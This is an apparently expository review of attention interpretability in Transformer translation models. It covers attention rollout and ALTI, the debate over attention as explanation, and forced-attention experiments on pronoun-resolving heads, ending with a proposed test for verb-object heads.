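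Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, estimates how much of each input token has reached each position. It averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix A and assumes that attention and the residual connection each supply half of the new vector. Multiplying the adjusted matrices gives the estimate for layer l:

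$$\hat{A}=0.5A+0.5I,\qquad R^{(l)}=\hat{A}^{(l)}\hat{A}^{(l-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection.

In a two-layer example with the words "reads old books", suppose each layer averages a word's current vector with its attention output. In the first layer, "books" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "old" and 0.2 on itself, while the other words attend only to themselves. The vector at the position of "books" is then 40% "old" and 60% "books". In the second layer, "reads" attends only to "books", and its new vector is 50% "reads", 20% "old" and 30% "books". Two fifths of the contribution from the position of "books" therefore comes from "old".

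This result depends heavily on the equal split. If attention supplied only 20% of each new vector, close to the BERT figure, the vector at "books" would still be 84% "books" after the first layer.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow through the network. For a single path with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, rollout multiplies the weights to get 0.4, while flow takes the smaller weight, 0.5.

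They tested both methods on a six-layer, eight-head encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and the attention each token received from the position the model uses to give its answer.

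| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | -0.11 | -0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights worked well in the first layer, where the tokens' information has not yet been mixed, but were almost useless in the next three. Rollout does not reliably fix this in every model. In a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, none of the three measures correlated above 0.14 with a gradient-based importance score.

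Researchers still use rollout, but they are more cautious about what it measures. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts a single number and interprets the results as propagation through attention, not as the exact evolution of the model's vectors.

### How much of its own word a position keeps

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà replaced the attention weights in rollout with their distance-based contributions to create ALTI. Because these contributions include the residual connection, ALTI doesn't need to assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Ferrando and colleagues then extended ALTI to full translation models as ALTI+. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), other researchers have since used ALTI+ scores to detect hallucinations, which are fluent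 translations unrelated to the source.

In a six-layer German-to-English encoder, 41% of the contribution to each final vector came from the input token at the same position. In a 12-layer multilingual encoder, the share was above 47%. With a 41% share, the other 23 tokens in a 24-token sentence would contribute the remaining 59%, an average of about 2.6% each, so the vector at each position still represents its own word far more than the average other word.

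The heads inside the encoder read vectors that have been through fewer layers than its final output. If each of the six layers kept the same share of a word's own contribution to its vector, that share would be about 86%. A third-layer head would then read vectors that are about 74% their own word, and a sixth-layer head about 48%. These are rough estimates, since the layers may not all mix words to the same degree.

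Ferrando and colleagues report that their curves closely match those of Voita, Sennrich and Titov, who estimated how much information a vector at each layer gives about its input token. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement makes the result more convincing.

Brunner and colleagues found much stronger mixing in BERT. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each token's vector was to small changes in the input tokens. The token's own input accounted for 31% of that sensitivity after the first layer and 11% after the last. Part of the gap may come from the method, since these gradients ignore the size of the input vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out.

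The token at the same position was still the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases in the last layers. A learned linear transformation could also identify 93% of the tokens from their final vectors by picking the closest match among the sentence's input tokens. Most of the information mixed in from other tokens came from nearby words, so the vector for "books" is more likely to contain information from a nearby "old" than from a word in another clause.

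Even when most of a position's vector comes from its own word, a head could take mainly the part that came from a neighbour, because the head's value matrix keeps only part of the vector. For example, a vector that is 84% "books" could pass on mainly information about "old".

### Ignoring the smaller weights

Recording only the largest weight can also make a weak preference look like a strong role. Suppose one head gives the objects of four verbs weights of 0.90, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the object receives the head's largest weight only in the first two cases, so its head accuracy is 50%. A second head gives every object a weight of 0.30, which is always its largest, so its accuracy is 100%, even though it gives objects less attention on average (0.30 against 0.475).

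Reporting the average weight on the related word alongside the accuracy would show the difference. The smaller weights matter least for the sharp positional heads and most for the rare-word head, which has low confidence.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. As Brunner and colleagues summarise it, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace constructed different attention weights that left a model's decision unchanged. They also found only weak to moderate correlations between attention weights and gradient-based importance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter agreed that such alternative weights are easy to find, but showed that they perform worse on a simple diagnostic task, so the learned weights contain something useful that the alternatives lack.

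Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing the attention weights ranked highest by gradients changed a model's decision sooner than removing the largest weights. These experiments mostly used older recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and had a single layer of attention, so the results may not hold for a six-layer encoder with 48 heads.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating two properties of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it correctly predicts how the model responds to changes. The explanation that a head links verbs to their objects is plausible because people also analyse sentences this way, but that doesn't make it faithful. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention weights are useful for forming hypotheses,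 which researchers must test by intervening in the model.

Much of this dispute concerns single predictions, whereas a role describes a head's behaviour over thousands of sentences. If a head's largest weight falls on the previous token 95% of the time, that figure is still correct even if other weights would give the same translation of one sentence. But the existence of such alternatives weakens the further claim that the translation depends on the original weights. Serrano and Smith's result gives particular reason not to use a large weight to explain why a model chose a certain verb ending in one sentence.

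Brunner and colleagues proved a related result for Transformers, that different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the transformed vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A head that gives all its attention to the second token outputs (1, 1), and so does a head that splits its attention equally between the first and third.

When each value vector has 64 numbers, different sets of attention weights can produce the same output in any sentence of more than 65 tokens. Matching the output imposes at most 64 equations on the weights, and making them sum to 1 adds another, so there are more unknown weights than equations. Shorter sentences normally don't have this problem unless their value vectors are related, as in the example. The sentences in the 2019 data are much shorter on average, so the problem should rarely affect the roles reported then.

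*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) bears more directly on roles, because it averages over about 2,100 sentences and uses grammar as its standard. In each sentence, one cue word determines the correct form of a hidden word. For example, "pictures" determines whether "The pictures of Martha" needs "do" or "does". In BERT, raw attention from the hidden word identified the cue less well than random scores did, and norms did better than raw attention.

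Value Zeroing, the paper's own method, gave the best results. It sets one token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights alone and measures how much the layer's output changes. By this measure, BERT did rely on the cue words. However, the comparison used one set of scores per layer, so the layer's other 11 heads could have hidden a syntactic head that attended to the cue.

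### Which roles are most at risk

Positional heads are the safest to interpret from their attention weights. Those weights are large, so differences in vector length and the rest of the distribution can have little effect. The main concern is mixing, because several of these heads are in the second and third layers, where the vector at the previous position may already contain information from its neighbours, including the current word. The head still attends to the previous position, but it is less certain that it passes on the previous word.

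Mixing is a more serious problem for syntactic heads, since Voita and colleagues found them in every layer except the first. The accuracy test can count a head as correct for attending from "reads" to "books" even if it mainly collects what an earlier head copied there from "old". The test can also count a miss when a later head gets information about the object by attending to "old", because an earlier next-token head has copied "books" into that position.

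The **rare-word head** is in the first layer, so mixing can't affect it. Its low confidence makes it vulnerable to the other two problems, but differences in vector length could mean that rare words contribute more than their weights suggest. In BERT, rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. If the same holds in a translation encoder, rare words would contribute more than their weights suggest in other heads too, which would make the rare-word head less distinctive. The pattern may not hold in a small encoder, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that a related word-frequency effect disappeared or reversed in smaller versions of BERT.

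### Repeating the role tests with contributions

The two translation studies that measure contributions did not repeat the tests of head roles. Kobayashi and colleagues examined alignment in decoder-encoder attention, while Ferrando and colleagues added up the contributions of all the heads in each encoder layer. Repeating the tests would require separate results for each encoder head, but no further training.

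For the first layer, a tester could replace the token with the largest weight by the token with the longest term, ‖αf(x)‖, and keep the rest of each test the same. For higher layers, the contributions from positions also have to be converted into contributions from words:

$$s_{ik}=\sum_j c_{ij}\,R_{jk}$$

Here c_ij is the head's own contribution from position j when it updates token i, measured, for example, as its term's share of the total length, and R_jk is ALTI's estimate of word k's share in position j. In the rollout example, "reads" takes everything from the position of "books", so "books" scores 0.6 and "old" scores 0.4. The object still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin than the head's attention weight of 1 suggests.

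This calculation assumes that the head draws on each word at a position in proportion to that word's share there, although its value matrix may favour one of them. One can test this by zeroing one word's value vectors in an earlier layer and measuring how much the later head's output changes. If a head's accuracy stays about the same under all these measures, its role does not depend on using attention weights as a shortcut. If the accuracy falls to the positional baseline, the label "syntactic" describes where the head attends but not which word's information it passes on.

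## Changing a head's attention to test its role

Measuring contributions can show which word's information a head passes on, but not whether the translation would change if the head attended elsewhere. Changing the head's attention in a running model tests this directly. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) did this for heads that might link a pronoun to its antecedent, the noun it stands for.

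Pronouns suit this kind of test because the correct translation often depends on one other word. In "Have you read the report? It is short", the German for "it" must be "er" because "Bericht" (report) is masculine. A feminine noun would require "sie" and a neuter one "es".

### Setting the share of attention

The method changes a head's scores before the softmax turns them into weights. It gives the chosen tokens new scores, so that together they receive a share C of the attention, and leaves all other scores alone. When the head updates token i, the new score for each token j in the chosen set 𝒳 is

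$$\tilde{H}_{ij}=\log\left(\frac{C}{|\mathcal{X}|\,(1-C)}\sum_{k\notin\mathcal{X}}\exp(H_{ik})\right)$$

where H_ik is the original score for token k and |𝒳| is the number of chosen tokens.

The formula follows from the softmax. If the exponentials of the other tokens' scores add up to S and the exponential of each chosen token's score is E, the chosen tokens' share of the attention is |𝒳|E / (|𝒳|E + S). Setting this equal to C gives E = CS / (|𝒳|(1 - C)), and the new score is the logarithm of E.

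If there is one chosen token, with S = 2 and C = 0.5, then E is 0.5 × 2 / 0.5 = 2. The new score is log 2, or about 0.69, and the token's share is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, as intended. With two chosen tokens, each would have an exponential of 1 and a share of 0.25. The method always splits C equally among the chosen tokens, even if the head originally favoured one piece of a split word.

C can't be exactly 0 or 1, because the formula would then take the logarithm of 0 or divide by 0. Mąka and colleagues therefore use 0.01 to test whether the model needs the head's attention to the relation, and 0.99 to test whether more attention to it would help.

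The change applies only when the head updates the pronoun, so the head works normally for every other token, unlike in ablation. Mąka and colleagues also tried a cruder change that spreads the head's attention from the pronoun evenly over all tokens. The results matched those for C = 0.01, but this version can't distinguish between two relations that start from the same word.

Other researchers change the weights after the softmax. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) multiplies a single weight by a chosen factor. In the example "She reads old books", the toy head gives "books" a weight of 0.76. Doubling that weight to 1.52 would raise the total of the head's weights from 1 to 1.76, so the head's output could change in size as well as in content. Changing the scores before the softmax keeps the total at 1.

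### Pronouns in two translation models

The experiment used two existing models. OPUS-MT translates from English into German and has six encoder layers of eight heads, like the 2019 models. NLLB-200 is multilingual, and the tested version has 600 million parameters and 12 encoder layers of 16 heads. Mąka and colleagues tested each model in its original form and after further training to read one or three previous sentences.

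They measured accuracy with contrastive tests in which the candidate translations differ only in a pronoun. The German test has 12,000 examples with three candidates each on average, so guessing would score about 33%. The French test has 14,000 examples with two candidates each, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Previous sentences | English-German | English-French |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0 | 81.46% | not tested |
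| OPUS-MT | 1 | 78.35% | not tested |
| OPUS-MT | 3 | 79.08% | not tested |
| NLLB-200 | 0 | 80.88% | 95.02% |
| NLLB-200 | 1 | 77.95% | 91.89% |

The rows use different examples, so the lower accuracy of the models that read previous sentences may not be caused by the added context. The models without previous sentences were tested only on examples where the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun, which are 2,400 of the 12,000 examples for German.

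Of the five relations that Mąka and colleagues studied, only the link from the English pronoun to its English antecedent lies inside the encoder. In OPUS-MT, a single encoder head, head 1 in the sixth layer, gave the antecedent a large weight. Reducing that attention lowered accuracy in all three versions of the model. Increasing it raised accuracy only in the version that reads three previous sentences, by 1.6 points, or about 190 more correct answers.

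Head 8 in the second layer did not normally attend to the antecedent, so a search based on attention weights would have missed it. Making it attend to the antecedent raised accuracy by up to 2 points, so its value matrix can evidently pass on information about the antecedent that later layers can use.

NLLB-200 gave the opposite result. From English into German, one of its 192 encoder heads (head 4 in the last layer) attended to the antecedent, but changing its attention did not affect accuracy. From English into French, several more encoder heads attended to the antecedent, and changing their attention had no effect either. Mąka and colleagues suggest that the effects were weaker for French because accuracy was already so high. This could explain why increasing attention brought no gain, but not why reducing it did no harm, since accuracy of 92% or 95% could still fall. The model probably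 gets the same information through other heads.

The most responsive heads were in the decoder. In OPUS-MT, head 4 of the last decoder layer links the German pronoun that the model is about to produce with its German antecedent. Forcing this attention down lowered the score by more than 10 points, and forcing it up raised the score by more than 5. The German noun is the better clue because it has a grammatical gender, whereas the English word "report" has none and could have several German translations with different genders. The test also favours the decoder because it supplies a correct translation of the previous sentences, but in normal use the model would have to rely on its own translation.

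Heads that attend to the words a person would consult don't necessarily have the most influence. For *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021), Yin, Fernandes and colleagues asked 20 professional translators to mark the words that helped them choose a French pronoun. In an English-French model, the best-matching encoder head gave these words 61% of its attention from the pronoun. The best decoder-encoder head gave them 13% and the best decoder self-attention head 10%, while uniform attention would have given them 4%. If the two models are similar, the encoder matches human judgement best even though pronoun translation depends more on the decoder.

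Yin and colleagues then trained models to attend to the marked words, which improved contrastive results by a relative 14.7%. In the two trained versions, the best encoder head's share fell from 61% to 50% and 53%, while the best decoder-encoder head's share rose from 13% to 28% and 63%. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from more encoder attention to the marked words.

### Six kinds of head

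Mąka and colleagues sort heads into six categories, according to whether each head attends to a relation and how changing its attention affects accuracy. The same head can belong to different categories for different relations.

| Category | Attends to the relation? | Accuracy at C = 0.01 | Accuracy at C = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending and fully responsive | Yes | Falls | Rises |
| Attending and negatively responsive | Yes | Falls | No gain |
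| Attending and positively responsive | Yes | No loss | Rises |
| Attending and non-responsive | Yes | No loss | No gain |
| Non-attending and positively responsive | No | No loss | Rises |
| Irrelevant | No | No loss | No gain |

Losses at 0.99 do not count towards the categories, because a head forced to give 99% of its attention to one relation has almost none left for the other words it normally uses. Gains at 0.01 do not count either.

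Attention weights can't distinguish the first four categories, which have very different implications for a head's role. If accuracy falls at 0.01, the head's attention pattern matters for the translation, and calling it a pronoun head is reasonable. If accuracy also rises at 0.99, the head has the role but attends too weakly in some sentences. If accuracy rises at 0.99 but doesn't fall at 0.01, the head probably shares the role with other heads, which compensate when its attention drops.

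An attending but non-responsive head attends to the relevant words, but changing its attention has no measurable effect on the translation of pronouns. Such heads are the biggest problem for anyone who infers heads' roles from their attention weights, because they could easily pass an accuracy test. Mąka and colleagues think these heads serve other tasks, but the heads may instead be redundant.

Attention weights also don't distinguish the last two categories. A head that doesn't attend to the relation, but responds positively when its attention is changed, could help with the relation. It doesn't do so in the model as trained, so calling it a pronoun head would be misleading.

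A head can matter to the model even if its attention correlates only weakly with accuracy. Mąka and colleagues also checked whether the model was more often right when a head gave the relation more weight. Changing the attention of some heads with low correlations still had a large effect. This is expected of heads that always attend strongly. If a head gives the antecedent 0.9 of its attention in every example, that attention doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with accuracy even if the model depends on the head.

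To see whether the gains from different heads overlap, researchers forced up the attention of the most promising heads in pairs. If two heads add 2 and 3 points separately but 4 together, the overlap is 1 out of 5 points, or 20%. The overlap was below 30% for every pair, so these heads mostly help with different examples. This doesn't show whether one head could replace another if the model lost it.

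### Training a head to attend more strongly

Mąka and colleagues next trained individual heads of OPUS-MT to produce the forced attention by themselves. They changed only the query and key parameters of one head at a time and froze everything else. The best result came from the decoder head described above:

| Version of OPUS-MT | Original accuracy | Forced attention | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
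| No previous sentences | 81.46% | 87.17% | 86.42% |
| One previous sentence | 78.35% | 83.53% | 82.08% |
| Three previous sentences | 79.08% | 86.28% | 82.04% |

The largest gain was 5 points, and BLEU on a general test set hardly changed (32.42 before training and 32.39 after). None of the trained heads was in the encoder, so the gain is not evidence about encoder roles.

Training recovered most of the forced gain when the model was given one sentence, but less than half when it was also given the three previous sentences. Mąka and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained few distant antecedents, or because the vectors that reach the head may not contain enough information to identify the right word. The second reason would limit what the test at 0.99 can show about any head, since forcing attention supplies the antecedent's position, which a trained head has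 to find. The forced gain is therefore closer to an upper limit on what training can achieve than to a forecast of it.

### A shortcut for large language models

In 2026, Maka and colleagues applied the method to four decoder-only language models that translate. The largest, EuroLLM 9B, has 1,344 heads, so testing each head separately on ten relations would require 13,440 runs of the test set. They estimate that this would take 5,824 hours on one graphics processor for the German pronoun test alone.

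Their shortcut uses gradients to choose which heads to test. For each example, they compute a loss from the probability of the correct word, P(c), and those of the wrong candidates, P(w):

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{w}P(w)-P(c)\Big)$$

If the correct pronoun has a probability of 0.3 and the best wrong one 0.5, the loss is 0.2. If the correct one is ahead, the loss is 0, so only the model's mistakes count. (The general version adds a margin, which they set to 0.) They then calculate how much the loss would fall if a head gave the relation slightly more attention, and average this over the test set:

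$$G=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\max_{i,j}\left(-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_d}{\partial S_{ij}}\right)$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of examples, S_ij is the attention weight, i runs over the tokens of the pronoun and j over those of the antecedent. One backward pass per example covers every head and relation. The researchers then force attention to 0.99 only for the 3% of head-relation pairs with the highest values of G. For EuroLLM 9B, this takes 175 hours instead of 5,824, and they report an overall saving of more than 96%.

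The ranking depends heavily on the choice of loss. Rankings were scored on how well they placed the pairs that improved accuracy at the top, with 1 as a perfect score. The contrastive loss scored between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven comparisons. The ordinary loss, which depends only on the correct word's probability, scored below 0.04 in six of them. A likely reason is that extra attention can make all the candidate pronouns more probable, which lowers the ordinary loss without changing the model's choice. The gradient score of Michel and colleagues also uses an ordinary translation loss, so it may not reliably identify heads that determine a particular grammatical choice.

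The study's 50 "phenomena" are combinations of four models, four target languages and four types of ambiguity: pronoun gender, formal or informal address, verbs that English leaves out, and noun endings that depend on such a missing verb.

Some heads improved accuracy when forced to attend to several relations, sometimes across languages and types of ambiguity. Maka and colleagues call them general-purpose heads and suggest that their outputs share a component useful for several tasks. The effects of forced attention on formality and noun endings were not statistically significant, so the evidence comes mainly from pronouns and missing verbs. Still, a tester who tries only one relation could easily label such a head too narrowly.

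The study also gives the clearest evidence that the strength of a head's attention can be a poor guide to its usefulness. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a smaller model, head 9 in layer 14 attends strongly from the pronoun being translated to the English pronoun. Maka and colleagues set this attention to values between 0.01 and 0.99, and accuracy never changed significantly. Across all heads and relations in this model, the correlation between average attention and the effect of forcing it to 0.99 was only 0.05.

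### Problems with forced attention

A model never trains with its attention forced to 0.99, so the forced head may produce vectors unlike any that later layers received in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this can happen. Suppose a model's vectors normally lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

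Three common methods of intervention have been found to produce such unnatural vectors, but forced attention was not tested. The change is harmless if later calculations ignore the unusual part. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused, because the output may then seem to confirm a role that the model doesn't normally have.

The second-layer head in OPUS-MT is more exposed to this problem than the sixth-layer head, because forcing it to attend to the antecedent moves it much further from its usual behaviour. The gain in accuracy is still informative, since a disturbance unrelated to the antecedent would be more likely to lower accuracy than raise it. Testing intermediate values also helps, because a sudden jump near 0.99 would be suspicious. Mąka and colleagues also tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the OPUS-MT version with one previous sentence, and accuracy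 mostly moved steadily in one direction.

The test at 0.01 has a different side effect, because the removed attention shifts to other words. In the toy head, reducing the weight on "books" from 0.76 to 0.01 raises the weight on "old" from 0.10 to 0.42. A loss in accuracy could then come from too much attention to "old" rather than too little to "books".

The tester also has to choose the relation in advance, so the method can't reveal an unexpected role. It requires sentences with the relevant words marked, and a test on which the model doesn't already score almost perfectly. For formality and noun endings, Maka and colleagues could examine only two of their ten relations, because the data didn't mark which context words mattered.

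### How to test a verb-object head

Neither study tested positional, syntactic or rare-word heads in this way, and no other published study seems to have. The link between a pronoun and its antecedent is coreference, which is not one of the four dependency relations from 2019.

Positional heads would be easy to test at 0.01, but they already give most of their attention to the neighbouring token, so there is little room for a gain at 0.99. For the rare-word head, the chosen tokens would be the two rarest in the sentence. Verb-object heads are the most promising candidates, because Voita and colleagues found that the object relation had the clearest margin over the positional baseline.

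The test needs sentences in which the translation of the verb depends on its object. "She runs a company" is "Sie leitet eine Firma" in German, but "She runs a race" needs "läuft" in place of "leitet". The verb comes before the object in these German sentences, so the decoder must choose it before producing the German noun and can't use that noun as a clue. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Use head accuracy on a separate set of sentences to find the heads that point from verbs to objects.
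2. For each test sentence, check whether the model gives the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one.
3. Repeat the test with the head's attention from the verb to the object set to 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99.
4. Repeat it again with the attention forced onto another noun, such as "Mondays" in "On Mondays she runs a company".

If accuracy falls at 0.01, the model needs this head to attend to objects in such sentences. If accuracy rises with 0.99 on the object but not with 0.99 on the other noun, the benefit is specific to the object. If it rises in both cases, the head may help in some other way, or the intervention may have side effects.

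A standard encoder has only 48 heads, so testing each one at attention weights of 0.01 and 0.99 takes 96 runs and doesn't require a gradient-based shortcut. Testing every head would also reveal those that could help with objects but don't normally attend to them.

If no single head makes a difference at 0.01, the tester should reduce the attention of all the verb-object heads together, in case they compensate for one another. Even then, accuracy might not fall, because the decoder can attend to "company" directly when it chooses the German verb.
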